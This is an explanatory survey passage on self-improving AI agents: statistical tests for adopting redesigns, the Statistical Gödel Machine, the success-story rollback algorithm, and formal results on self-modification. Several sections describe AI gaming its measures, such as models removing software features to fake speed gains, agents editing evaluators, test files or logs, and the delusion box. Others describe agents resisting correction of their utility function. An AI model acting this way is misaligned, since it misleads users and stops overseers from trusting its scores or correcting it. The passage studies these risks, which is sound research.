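The experiments also favour frequent revision because only attempts at a solution counted towards the limit of 100, and revisions did not. Under the cost–benefit rule, an agent should revise early and often if C is close to zero and it can easily reverse a change. If each revision used up ten attempts, the agent would have reason to wait for stronger evidence, but these experiments don't show whether Organon would do so.

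### Who should make the decision

Liu and van der Schaar argue that agents should learn to make more of these judgements themselves. They call an agent's ability to assess and adapt its own learning intrinsic metacognition, and use extrinsic metacognition for fixed procedures designed by people. In their view, a fixed procedure may fail on a different kind of task, as when it relies on checking final answers and the new task has no checkable answers. It can also become outdated as the agent improves. Song and colleagues' work on the generation–verification gap provides an example, because an agent's ability to solve problems can outgrow its ability to check its solutions.

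Liu and van der Schaar's best example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It keeps track of its skills and uses them to choose its next task. It did better than agents that followed external guidance, including a sequence of tasks designed by an expert. This supports letting an agent choose what to practise, but it is weaker support for letting an agent decide when to redesign itself, because Voyager's method of learning new skills never changed. They acknowledge that their case studies are preliminary and that the advantage of intrinsic metacognition still needs systematic testing.

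They also warn that an agent with full control might get stuck in a loop of learning that achieves nothing, develop unsafe behaviour, or move away from what people want. Language models can also misjudge their own abilities, which would make the agent's own judgements less reliable.

A realistic error in the agent's estimate could reverse the decision in the example. The true chance that the candidate is better is 40%, and with 1,000 tasks left the agent should adopt it untested only if that chance is above 67%. Overestimating the chance by more than 27 percentage points would therefore lead the agent to adopt the candidate untested when it should not. Kaddour and colleagues found that models overestimated the success of finished software fixes by 34 to 55 points. Models may be better or worse at judging redesigns than individual fixes, but the result is a reason not to base the decision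 on the agent's own estimate alone.

Another reason for caution is that an agent that can change its own methods may still need a person to decide which changes are worth keeping. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could create, modify and test its own problem-solving rules. But according to a survey of self-improving agents by Ren and colleagues, Schmidhuber objected that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

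Keeping the decision outside the agent has drawbacks too. People are slow to approve changes, and the agent keeps its faults while it waits. A fixed rule is faster but can't account for situations its designers didn't foresee. A rule that allows a redesign only after every 100 tasks would have made Organon's agent repeat the import line failure for its entire run.

Liu and van der Schaar propose that people could set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them, or hand over more control as the agent proves reliable. For a redesign, the agent could diagnose the fault, build the candidate and estimate its benefit, because it has the most detailed record of its failures. An outside process could track the costs and compare the agent's past estimates with the results. If candidates that the agent gave a 70% chance of being better were better only 40% of the time, the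 process could use 40% in the cost–benefit rule. Liu and van der Schaar also want agents that learn by trial and error to stay in isolated test environments until people can monitor them continuously and intervene.

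## Testing a redesign and undoing one that fails

Unlike the perfect test in the cost–benefit examples, a real test is noisy, and an agent that keeps redesigning itself has to run it many times. If a useless candidate has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 useless candidates passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 useless candidates, it is over 99%.

Many self-modifying agents use a weaker rule and keep any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. A candidate that is only as good as the incumbent then passes almost half the time. Using the same tasks every round makes this worse, because the agent builds later candidates on changes that happened to suit those tasks.

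In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) measured the effect of this rule on three small language models. In each round, another model proposed an edit to the agent's instructions, and the agent kept the edit if its score on the same 40 maths problems rose. The agent's answers varied at random, and no large improvement was available. The agents adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no improvement on 120 fresh problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the largest kept changing its instructions without losing accuracy. Each model had only three runs, and 120 problems are too few to detect very small gains.

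### Testing by betting

ZayxShawn's alternative turns the comparison into a series of imaginary bets. The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same tasks, and the agent ignores every task that both solve or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of its current stake on the candidate in each remaining task. The stake grows by half if only the candidate succeeds and falls by half if only the incumbent does. The agent adopts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough (1.5⁸ is about 25.6), as are ten wins and one loss.

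If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, every bet is fair at best, so the expected stake never rises above 1. The stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. This holds even if the agent checks after every task and stops at any point. With an ordinary significance test, frequent checking would give a candidate that is no better many extra chances to pass.

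Under the same noisy conditions, agents using the betting test adopted fewer than one edit per run. In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful line in the instructions, so that removing it would bring a large, real gain. Agents using the betting test adopted only that edit in each run, while agents using the simple rule adopted three or more edits, of which 30% to 42% were useless. The betting test detects small gains less reliably. When the planted line was milder and removing it was worth about 18 points, agents using the test gained 14 on average.

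The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so an agent that tests 100 useless candidates may adopt up to five of them on average.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The Statistical Gödel Machine limits the risk over the agent's whole life. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, a paper they revised in 2026, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The procedure has five steps:

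1. The agent proposes candidates and may screen them on development tasks, which don't count in the final test.
2. It freezes the chosen candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule, the way of drawing tasks and the test.
3. It numbers the attempt k and reserves an error allowance αₖ, the highest chance it will accept of adopting a candidate that isn't an improvement.
4. It runs both versions on freshly drawn tasks and adopts the candidate only if the paired scores pass the test at level αₖ.
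5. It records the result and counts the allowance as spent, even if the candidate failed or something interrupted the test.

One way to set the allowances is

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

where δ is the total risk the agent will accept. With δ = 0.05, the first allowance is 0.025, the second about 0.008 and the tenth about 0.0005. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first K allowances add up to δ × [1 − 1/(K + 1)], which is always less than δ.

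The guarantee has a short proof. Call an adoption false if the new version's true average score is no higher than the old one's. Whatever happened before attempt k, a candidate that isn't an improvement passes with a probability of at most αₖ. The chance that attempt k ends in a false adoption is therefore also at most αₖ. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

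P(any false adoption) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

The proof doesn't need the attempts to be independent, so it still holds when candidates build on earlier ones, as they may. But each test must be valid given everything that came before it, so the agent has to freeze the candidate before drawing the tasks. If it picked a candidate after seeing the results, it could pick one that scored well by chance.

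With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every version the agent ever adopts is better than the one it replaced. This guarantee is weaker than Schmidhuber's target theorem because it doesn't cover whether the agent would do better to wait for another rewrite. It also doesn't ensure progress, since an agent can meet it by rejecting every candidate.

### The cost of a reliable test

Wu and colleagues give a number of pairs that is enough for one simple test:

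n > (2/g²) × [√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β)]²

Here g is the candidate's true gain in average score, and β is the chance that the test misses it. For a gain of 0.05 and 80% power, β is 0.2. At the first attempt, this gives 800 × (1.92 + 1.27)², or about 8,100 pairs. With δ still at 0.05, other gains and later attempts need:

| True gain | First attempt | Tenth attempt | Hundredth attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
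| 0.10 | 2,000 pairs | 3,300 pairs | 4,500 pairs |
| 0.05 | 8,100 pairs | 13,100 pairs | 18,200 pairs |
| 0.01 | 203,000 pairs | 327,000 pairs | 454,000 pairs |

The shrinking allowance increases the number of pairs needed fairly slowly, but halving the gain to be detected quadruples it. Each pair takes two attempts at a task, so 8,100 pairs require 16,200 attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine tried even its strongest versions on only 200 tasks.

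The agent often needs far fewer pairs. The simple test allows for scores that vary as much as possible, but two versions of a coding agent usually agree on most tasks. Suppose the candidate alone succeeds on 12.5% of tasks and the incumbent alone on 7.5%. The true gain is again 0.05, but a test that counts only the disagreements needs roughly 630 pairs at the first attempt and 1,400 at the tenth.

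The cost of testing can decide whether a redesign is worthwhile. In the earlier cost–benefit example, the agent could spend 20 to build a candidate with a 40% chance of gaining 0.05 per task. If each test attempt costs 0.01, the simple test costs 162. With a 20% chance of missing a real gain, the agent then needs about 11,400 remaining tasks to break even. The sharper test costs about 13 and lowers the break-even point to about 2,000 tasks.

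### Simulations and a learning run

Wu and colleagues first tried their method on a problem small enough to calculate every true score. The agent had to approximate the integrals of 36 functions, and its design was a single setting, the number of slices it cut each interval into. An approximation counted as a success if its error was within a fixed tolerance. In each run, the agent started with 16 slices and considered 40 changes.

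Screening alone meant adopting any setting that did better on eight randomly drawn tasks. Two other policies followed the screening with a betting test on up to 1,024 more pairs. One allowed a 5% risk of error in every test, while the other, the Statistical Gödel Machine, lowered the allowed risk over successive tests so that it totaled 5%. The results are from 2,000 runs at each tolerance.

| Tolerance | Policy | Runs with a false adoption | Final success rate | Pairs per run |
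| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | 5% risk in every test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening alone | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | 5% risk in every test | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |
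| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0% | 33.3% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, the second test prevented many mistakes, but the shrinking allowance didn't help. The policy with a 5% risk in every test also made no false adoptions, and it used fewer resources. Screening alone made at least one mistake in most runs, but its final success rate was only two points lower, and it used about a ninth of the resources. An agent that makes many small mistakes can recover from them if it keeps finding improvements.

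At the stricter tolerance, screening alone was enough. The better settings probably solved every task that the worse ones did. If so, a worse setting could never win a comparison, no matter how few tasks the agent drew.

A second simulation mixed helpful, useless and harmful candidates. Here the shrinking allowance did reduce the share of runs with a false adoption, from between 3.4% and 4.0% to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the false adoptions it prevented were changes with no effect, and it also made the agent reject more of the useful changes. When the largest available gain was 0.10, the Statistical Gödel Machine adopted about 0.3 useful changes per run, compared with 1.3 under the policy with a 5% risk in every test. Its final score was lower in all four versions of the simulation.

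One reason is that the simulation allowed only 512 observations per test. A candidate with a gain of 0.10 had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level but less than a 5% chance at the tenth attempt's allowance. Even the best possible test would have passed it only about 15% of the time at that smaller allowance. Wu and colleagues prove that with a cap on observations and shrinking allowances, an agent will almost certainly stop adopting changes at some point, even if it runs forever and improvements remain. The proof gives no useful estimate of when this will happen. Resetting the allowances would let the agent adopt changes again, but it would lose the lifetime guarantee.

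The researchers also used the procedure to train an image classifier. In each of two rounds, they trained three copies of the incumbent with different learning rates and chose the copy that did best on development images. They then compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 fresh random draws from a separate pool. In the first round, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and the incumbent alone on 954, so the candidate replaced it. In the second, the candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but it alone was right on 401 fresh draws and the incumbent alone on 405, so the procedure rejected it. A later check on 12,804 other images found a difference of 0.04 points between the two.

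Each of these confirmations took about half a minute, while the training took about four hours. Testing a coding agent takes much longer because the agent may work on one task for many minutes. The run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two attempts are too few to measure how often it makes mistakes over a long life.

In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count some of their earlier results as certified improvements. In one, a classifier gained an average of 2.35 points over 25 paired training runs, but the lower limit on the true gain was almost 80 points below zero.

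### Keeping the test out of the agent's reach

The guarantee holds only if the agent can't alter the evaluator, the confirmation tasks, the test or the record of used allowances. For example, suppose an agent with δ = 0.05 loses that record and resets k to 1 after every tenth attempt, perhaps because it crashes and restarts without its log. Each group of ten attempts then carries a risk of up to 0.045, so after 200 attempts the limit on the total risk is about 0.91.

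An agent that can edit its evaluator may raise its score without improving its work, and the statistical test will pass the edit if the score is reliably higher. Wu and colleagues therefore require a separate argument for any change to the evaluator or the test, so a self-modifying agent built on their method can redesign only its other parts.

Some recent systems draw a similar boundary. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its harness, another name for the scaffold around a language model. The agent can't modify any of the safeguards, which include isolated test environments and a scan for attempts to cheat the evaluation. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows edits to a local evaluator, but only when its verdicts differ from those of a real-world evaluator. The system can therefore repair a faulty test, but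 it still needs an outside standard to detect the fault.

### Related adoption tests

Regulators of medical software face a similar problem when a manufacturer keeps updating a program that learns from patient data. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) considers a rule that approves an update if it is better on at least one measure and not much worse on any other. Each approval may be reasonable, but small losses can add up, a problem drug researchers call bio-creep. If every update may lose one point on some measure, ten updates can lose ten points.

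Comparing every update with the original program instead of the current one limits the total loss, but it could allow an update that erases all the program's later gains. In simulations, bio-creep was common under simple policies like these. Feng, Emerson and Simon also designed policies that limit the number or proportion of bad approvals over time. These greatly reduced bio-creep while still approving most useful updates. The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids the problem by requiring each update to strictly improve one overall score.

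Their error limits assume the patient population stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such methods lose their guarantee if the data change over time. The Statistical Gödel Machine has the same weakness. A candidate that passed on last year's tasks may be worse on this year's, and dividing the risk allowance between the years doesn't solve this.

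A redesign can change the tasks an agent receives. For example, a coding agent that becomes better at large projects may start to receive more of them. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) adds a correction for this to the Statistical Gödel Machine's test. The more a candidate shifts the distribution of scores, the more the correction lowers its estimated gain. Sengupta doesn't prove that the combined method is safe, and notes that it may reject candidates indefinitely. Sengupta left this test out of the experiments on real coding tasks because it took too long.

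An edit that helps an agent solve some tasks can make it fail others, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits often did. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore consider failed and previously solved tasks separately. They approve an edit only if its gain on the failed tasks is larger than its greatest possible loss on the previously solved ones, after allowing for measurement error.

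Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and a candidate redesign would solve 10% of those, which adds 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 to its overall success rate. If the candidate changes the success rate on previously solved tasks by an average of 5 percentage points in either direction, the overall loss is at most 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the candidate is an improvement. If the average change is 8 points, the possible loss is 0.048, which exceeds the gain. The rule then rejects the candidate even if some of the changes were gains, because it counts every change as a possible loss.

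This caution limits how far an agent can improve. An agent that solves 96% of its tasks can gain at most 4 points from its failures. If the rule allows for a 5-point drop on the other 96%, the possible loss is 4.8 points overall, so no candidate can pass. Cai and colleagues propose a second rule that allows further improvement by measuring a candidate's losses instead of assuming the worst. But the remaining gains take more work to verify as they get smaller.

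### The success-story algorithm

A redesign that passes a sound test can still turn out badly. The agent's tasks may change, or the redesign may make later redesigns less effective, which comparing current scores can't detect. The agent then needs a way to undo the redesign.

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes an agent that adopts changes without testing them first and judges them by the reward it earns afterwards. Before each change, the agent saves the parts it is about to overwrite. At each checkpoint, it compares its reward per step since the previous checkpoint with its reward per step since the one before that. If the more recent rate is higher, it keeps the changes and records the new checkpoint. Otherwise, it undoes every change made since the previous checkpoint,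 deletes that checkpoint and repeats the comparison with the ones that remain.

Let R(t) be the total reward up to step t, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the surviving checkpoints in order. After the procedure, the agent's history satisfies

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

The agent has therefore earned reward at a higher average rate since each surviving set of changes than since the previous checkpoint.

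Suppose an agent has earned 100 by step 400, 210 by step 700 and 300 by step 1,000. It made one change just after step 400 and another just after step 700. At step 1,000, it calculates:

| Measured from | Reward | Steps | Reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 300 | 1,000 | 0.300 |
| Step 400 | 200 | 600 | 0.333 |
| Step 700 | 90 | 300 | 0.300 |

The rate since step 700 is lower than the rate since step 400, so the agent undoes the second change. The rate since step 400 is higher than the rate since the start, so it keeps the first.

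Unlike CUSUM, this procedure doesn't need figures for the normal and declined success rates. It also gives an early change credit for later changes it made possible, because the agent always measures reward up to the present. In a summary titled *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, Schmidhuber (2011) emphasises that the agent remains ready to undo any change it has ever made. The agent tests each surviving change again at the next checkpoint.

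### Experiments with undoing

The clearest evidence that undoing changes helps comes from an experiment in a maze with seven goals at increasing distances. The agent searched for short programs that led to each goal. Whenever it found one, it made that program's instructions more likely in later searches. Schmidhuber and colleagues compared agents that kept all these changes with agents that used the success-story algorithm, and tuned the learning rate separately for each.

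When the agents carried their experience through all four stages of the experiment, undoing changes reduced the total search from 1.82 million steps to 0.87 million. When they started afresh at each stage, it reduced the total from 1.67 million to 1.05 million. With the algorithm, the agent also solved every task at all the learning rates the researchers tried, many of which failed without it.

After finding the shortest program for the fifth goal, the agent was strongly biased towards it, but that program was a poor starting point for the sixth goal. When too many steps passed without a reward, the agent undid some of its changes, which sped up the search for the next program. By the end of the four-stage run, the agent with the success-story algorithm had 63 surviving changes, while the agent that never undid any had 996.

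In another experiment, two agents had to cooperate in a space with obstacles. Agent A had to find a key and open a door for agent B, which then had to go through, find a second key and open another door. Whichever agent then touched the goal received a reward of 5, and the other received 3. The earlier steps earned no reward.

At first, the agents reached the goal about once every 300,000 cycles of the algorithm. Within 130,000 trials, the average trial had become 60 times shorter, at about 5,000 cycles, averaged over four simulations. Several variants of Q-learning couldn't solve the task. But the result doesn't show how much the undoing contributed, because the agents also represented and modified their behaviour differently from Q-learning, and Schmidhuber and colleagues report no version without undoing.

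In a third experiment, an agent learned to calculate increasingly complex formulas and adjusted how often it modified itself. The instructions that modified the agent could also make further modifications more or less likely. In a typical run, the agent soon began modifying itself much more often, then much less often near the end, when it had little left to learn. It made about 500,000 modifications, of which about 200 survived.

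### Luck and changes in the environment

The success-story algorithm evaluates each change on a single stretch of experience and does not correct for luck. A change that does nothing has about an even chance of passing its first checkpoint. If the period just before the change was unlucky, the agent may then keep the change indefinitely, because it continues to compare its later results with that period.

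The algorithm also can't separate a better design from an easier environment. If the tasks become easier just after a useless change, the algorithm attributes the improvement to the change. Harder tasks can lead the agent to undo a good change. In the example above, reward per step rose from 0.25 to 0.367 after the first change. Suppose the tasks become much harder after step 1,000 and the agent earns a total reward of only 90 in the next 600 steps. At step 1,600, its average reward per step is 0.150 since step 1,000, 0.2417 since step 400 and 0.2438 since the start. It therefore undoes every change from step 400 onward, including the good one, and returns to its original design.

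If an agent makes several changes between two checkpoints, it has to keep or undo them together. It may therefore keep a harmful change because a more helpful one outweighs it, or lose a helpful change when it undoes a harmful one. Later changes also depend on earlier ones, so the agent can't undo an old change without undoing everything after it. *SafeEvolve* (2026) avoids some of these problems by changing only one component of the harness at a time and testing the old and new versions on the same tasks.

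Spacing checkpoints further apart reduces the effect of luck but leaves bad changes in place for longer. In the two-agent experiment and the one with formulas, an agent's own instructions could influence when the next checkpoint came. Schmidhuber argues that an agent can therefore learn to wait until its results are reliable. But a bad change could also delay the checkpoint that would undo it.

Before undoing a change, an agent can run its saved version and its current one on the same tasks, as it would after a CUSUM alarm. This matters most if the current version passed a strict test before adoption, because discarding it after one bad week would let random variation back into the decision. But the comparison takes time, so if the current version might be deleting files, it is safer to restore the saved one first and test afterwards.

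### What restoring the old version leaves unchanged

Restoring an agent's old code doesn't reverse what the failed version has already done. Files it deleted stay deleted, messages it sent have already reached people, and the tasks it failed may no longer be available. Wu and colleagues add that an agent can't recover the resources it has spent or the opportunities it would have had on a different path.

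An agent may also need to restore more than its code. In the image-classifier experiment, the researchers saved each model together with the state of its training algorithm, because the same model with a different training state would have learned differently. A language-model agent's memory may contain notes that the failed version wrote. If the agent restores only its code, it may follow bad advice in those notes. If it also restores its old memory, it loses any record of why the change failed and may make the same change again. It could avoid both problems by restoring the old memory and keeping a separate log of failed changes.

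Current systems do some of this. SafeEvolve stores each accepted edit with the evidence for it and the information needed to reverse it. According to Cai and colleagues, MOSS asks its user to approve each update and restores the previous version if the new one fails its health checks. Such checks can catch a version that crashes but may miss one that runs normally and solves slightly fewer tasks. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) still lists the rules for undoing a change as future work, along with canary deployment, in which a new version handles a small share of the work before it takes over the rest.

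Even a complete copy of the old version may not perform as it did before. If the failed version has converted a database to a new format, for example, the old code may no longer work. The agent therefore has to test the restored version in the current environment instead of relying on its saved score.

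## What happens when the agent misjudges itself

An agent that misjudges itself may replace a sound design after a false alarm, keep a failing design, adopt a harmful change that scores well, or change the measure of its performance instead of the performance itself. Some of these mistakes are easy to notice, but others leave nothing unusual in the agent's records. The agent will restore its old version only if it or someone else notices that the new one is worse.

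| Error | How it shows | Who could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing a sound design | The old version does as well or better on the same tasks | The agent, if it saved the old version |
| Keeping a failing design | Steady results and no alarm | Someone who knows how another design does on the same tasks |
| Adopting a harmful change that scores well | A higher score, but losses on work the evaluator doesn't cover | Users, or a tester with different tasks |
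| Changing the measure | A higher score, often near the maximum, for work that is no better | Someone who checks the work itself or reads the changed code |

Replacing a design needlessly is usually the least harmful of these errors. If an agent replaces a design that averages 0.60 points per task with one that averages 0.55, and notices after 200 tasks, it has lost 10 points in total, plus the resources spent on building and testing. Keeping a failing design can do more harm because the agent may never discover the mistake.

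A harmful change can score well even if the evaluator works as intended. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes language models that had to make software run faster and sometimes removed features to fake a gain. A program with fewer features may run faster and still pass its tests, but some users will miss the removed features.

An agent that changes how it measures its performance also loses the ability to notice later failures. If its recorded score is 1.00, it sees no shortfall and has no reason to redesign itself, whether its real success rate is 0.60 or 0.20.

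### How the agent values its future

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will normally protect its goals, because its future versions are more likely to achieve a goal if they still pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this is true only of agents that calculate the value of their plans in a particular way.

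At each step, the agent in their model chooses an action in the world and also the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The utility function gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the sum

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later steps count for less. With γ = 0.9, an agent that gets the maximum at every step has a total of 10.

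In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and its utility is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it submit a command, in place of a move, that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent's utility averages 0.6 per step if it plays well and 0.1 if it plays carelessly. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing the command. The table adds these numbers to their comparison.

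| Type of agent | How it values a plan | Value of keeping the utility function | Value of replacing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming its policy won't change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, predicting how its changed self will play | 6 | 1 |

All three agents have the same beliefs about chess. The hedonistic agent submits the command because its future self will rate every position as perfect. The realistic agent predicts the same thing but rejects the command, since a player satisfied with any position has no reason to play well. The ignorant agent has no preference, so it might submit the command by accident. Everitt and colleagues consider the hedonistic agent the most dangerous because it might end up caring only about its own survival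 and be hard to stop.

A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will provably adopt only policies that also act optimally by the original utility function. Choosing a successor that would act worse after some observation has a lower value than keeping the present policy, so an optimal agent wouldn't do it. The successor it does choose is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies to the successor's own choice. The theorem covers only the situations that the agent reaches. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had proved a weaker result, that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself.

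The theorem offers little help to an agent that performs poorly. It assumes the agent's policy is already the best possible by the agent's own beliefs, so no redesign could raise its expected utility. An agent with the dogmatic prior meets this condition and would keep avoiding option B. The theorem also assumes the agent knows exactly how each action will change it.

A realistic agent can make its own misjudgements permanent. Exploration usually lowers expected utility according to the agent's current beliefs, so Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may remove any exploration rule built into it. It would then have no way to discover that an option it rejected was better. A realistic agent would also resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function.

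### Small errors that can grow

No real agent optimises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model to find out what happens when the agent is slightly worse than perfect. They assume that:

- the agent can modify itself in any way at any step
- a modification has no direct effect on the environment and brings no reward or penalty in itself
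- nobody outside can correct the agent
- the agent runs forever and discounts the future at a constant rate

They then calculate the worst that could happen, which may be much worse than what usually does.

They call an agent an ε-optimiser if its expected total utility is within ε of the best possible. If an agent is an ε-optimiser at the start, its expected loss from step t onward, measured as if step t were the new start, can be as large as

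min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

The second term is the most that any agent could lose. The first term grows exponentially with t because of discounting. A loss of 1 at step t reduces the total at the start by only γ^(t−1), so the agent can accept larger losses the later they come.

In one example, a good action gives a reward of 1 at each step and a bad action gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the maximum discounted total is 10, and ε = 0.1 is 1% of that. The agent repeatedly replaces its policy with a slightly different one. The first 44 versions take the good action, and every later version takes the bad one.

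| Starting from step | Loss in this example | Largest possible loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.29 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.56 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10 | 10 |

The plan is within 1% of the best one at step 1, but by step 45 the agent gets nothing and never will again. If γ were 0.99 and the error were again 1% of the maximum, this would take about 460 steps.

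An agent can overlook a rare loss just as it can overlook a distant one. Suppose some observation has a 1% chance of appearing at the first step, and the agent adopts a version of itself that gets no reward after seeing it. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses 9 if the observation appears but only 0.09 on average, which is still within the limit of 0.1.

If people care only about the discounted total, the agent in the table has lost almost nothing. Tětek and colleagues are concerned about designers who want good performance far into the future but use discounting to make the calculations manageable. The contrast with an agent that can't modify itself also depends on the assumption that such an agent stays within ε of the best in every situation. A self-modifying agent loses this assurance because its successors may not meet the same standard.

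### When only the agent's knowledge is wrong

Tětek and colleagues also study agents that optimise perfectly but have inaccurate knowledge. The agent may have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the environment, or a discount factor that is too low. In each case, the limit on its loss doesn't grow with time. The agent and every successor choose the best policy according to their inaccurate knowledge, so later versions are no further from the best policy than the first one could have been.

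A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. Suppose the agent's probability for any set of possible next observations is never off by more than e. The limit on its loss is then

2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−e))

With γ = 0.9, this is 1.65 out of a possible 10 if e is 0.01, and 9.47 if e is 0.1. For the agent that is 95% sure of hell, the formula gives about 18, which guarantees nothing because no agent can lose more than 10.

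An agent that is wrong about its own performance may or may not have this protection. Suppose it estimates the success rate of each version of itself, every estimate is within 0.02 of the truth, and the agent adopts a new version only if the estimate rises. Then, after any number of redesigns,

true rate of the latest version ≥ its estimate − 0.02 ≥ estimate for the original − 0.02 ≥ true rate of the original − 0.04

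The agent can lose at most 0.04 in total, because the errors don't accumulate. Tětek and colleagues use essentially the same argument for inaccurate knowledge.

Now suppose the agent estimates only the effect of each change and overrates every change by 0.02. A change that lowers the success rate by 0.01 then seems to raise it by 0.01. After 20 such changes, the success rate has fallen by 0.20, but the agent believes it has risen by 0.20. Each estimate is as accurate as before, but the errors accumulate because the agent never compares its current version with the original.

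An agent that overrates all its versions by the same amount, say 0.40, still ranks them correctly, but it may see no reason to look for a better one. An overestimate of 0.40 is within the range that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished fixes.

The protection also depends on where the error comes from. In the model, it applies to an agent that has wrong beliefs but still works out exactly which policy is best according to them. A coding agent can't calculate how a new prompt would change its behaviour, so it is an imperfect optimiser, and the exponential result applies. The model also keeps the agent's beliefs unchanged through every modification. A real agent might rewrite the code or instructions it uses to judge itself, and its errors could then grow from one version to the next.

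Knowing that it is imperfect wouldn't necessarily help the agent. Tětek and colleagues point out that in their model, any reasoning about the error is subject to the same error. They leave open whether an agent that could reason about its limits more reliably would be more reluctant to modify itself.

### The delusion box

An agent can also misjudge itself by interfering with what it observes. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which they give to agents closely modelled on AIXI. In Hibbard's account of the device, the agent chooses two things at each step, an action and a function d. The environment responds to the action with an observation, and the agent receives

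o = d(observation from the environment)

The agent can choose a d that leaves observations alone, or one that turns every observation into "maximum reward".

Ring and Orseau argue that a reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises the reward it observes, will use the box once it is sure enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because the reward is 1 if the box works. If the agent expects an average of 0.6 without the box, not using it is worth at most

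0.6P + (1 − P)

where the last term generously allows a reward of 1 in a world that has no box. At P = 0.5, this upper limit is 0.8, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. At P = 0.8, using the box is worth at least 0.80 and not using it at most 0.68. The switch becomes certain once P is above about 0.71, and the agent can raise P by experimenting. Hibbard notes that the arguments aren't complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau write them formally.

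They reach the same conclusion for an agent that pursues a goal defined by its observations and for one that tries to predict its next observation. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the prediction-seeking agent uses the box because the box's output is more predictable than the real environment. A knowledge-seeking agent, which prefers observations it considered unlikely, doesn't use the box consistently, because an observation it wrote for itself can't teach it much.

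The theorem about realistic agents doesn't exclude this behaviour. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess player would refuse to replace its utility function but might alter the chess program to give a high reward without a win. The player would keep the same goal but receive false information about whether it had achieved it.

An agent inside the box would pass most of the checks described so far. CUSUM would detect no failures, the latest version would never score below an earlier one, and the regret estimated from rewards would be zero. Some coding agents can produce a similar effect by editing the test files or logs that determine their score.

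Hibbard's remedy is to define utility by the state of the world instead of the agent's observations. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and seen, then calculates utility from the model. Hibbard's example is his dogs, whose happiness matters to him. When they are out of sight, he judges how they are from what he knows about them. A film on television changes what he sees but not his beliefs about the dogs, so watching it doesn't satisfy his wish for them to be well. Such an agent would gain nothing from the delusion box, because false observations wouldn't improve the world and would make its model worse.

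This remedy requires designers to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model. If the description doesn't match anything in the model, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard demonstrates the method with two simple examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The method also depends on an accurate model, although *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems first, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. A coding agent that followed Hibbard's advice would ask whether the bug was gone and treat the test report as only one piece of evidence, so it would rely more on its own judgement, which is often overconfident.

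### An agent that removed the evidence

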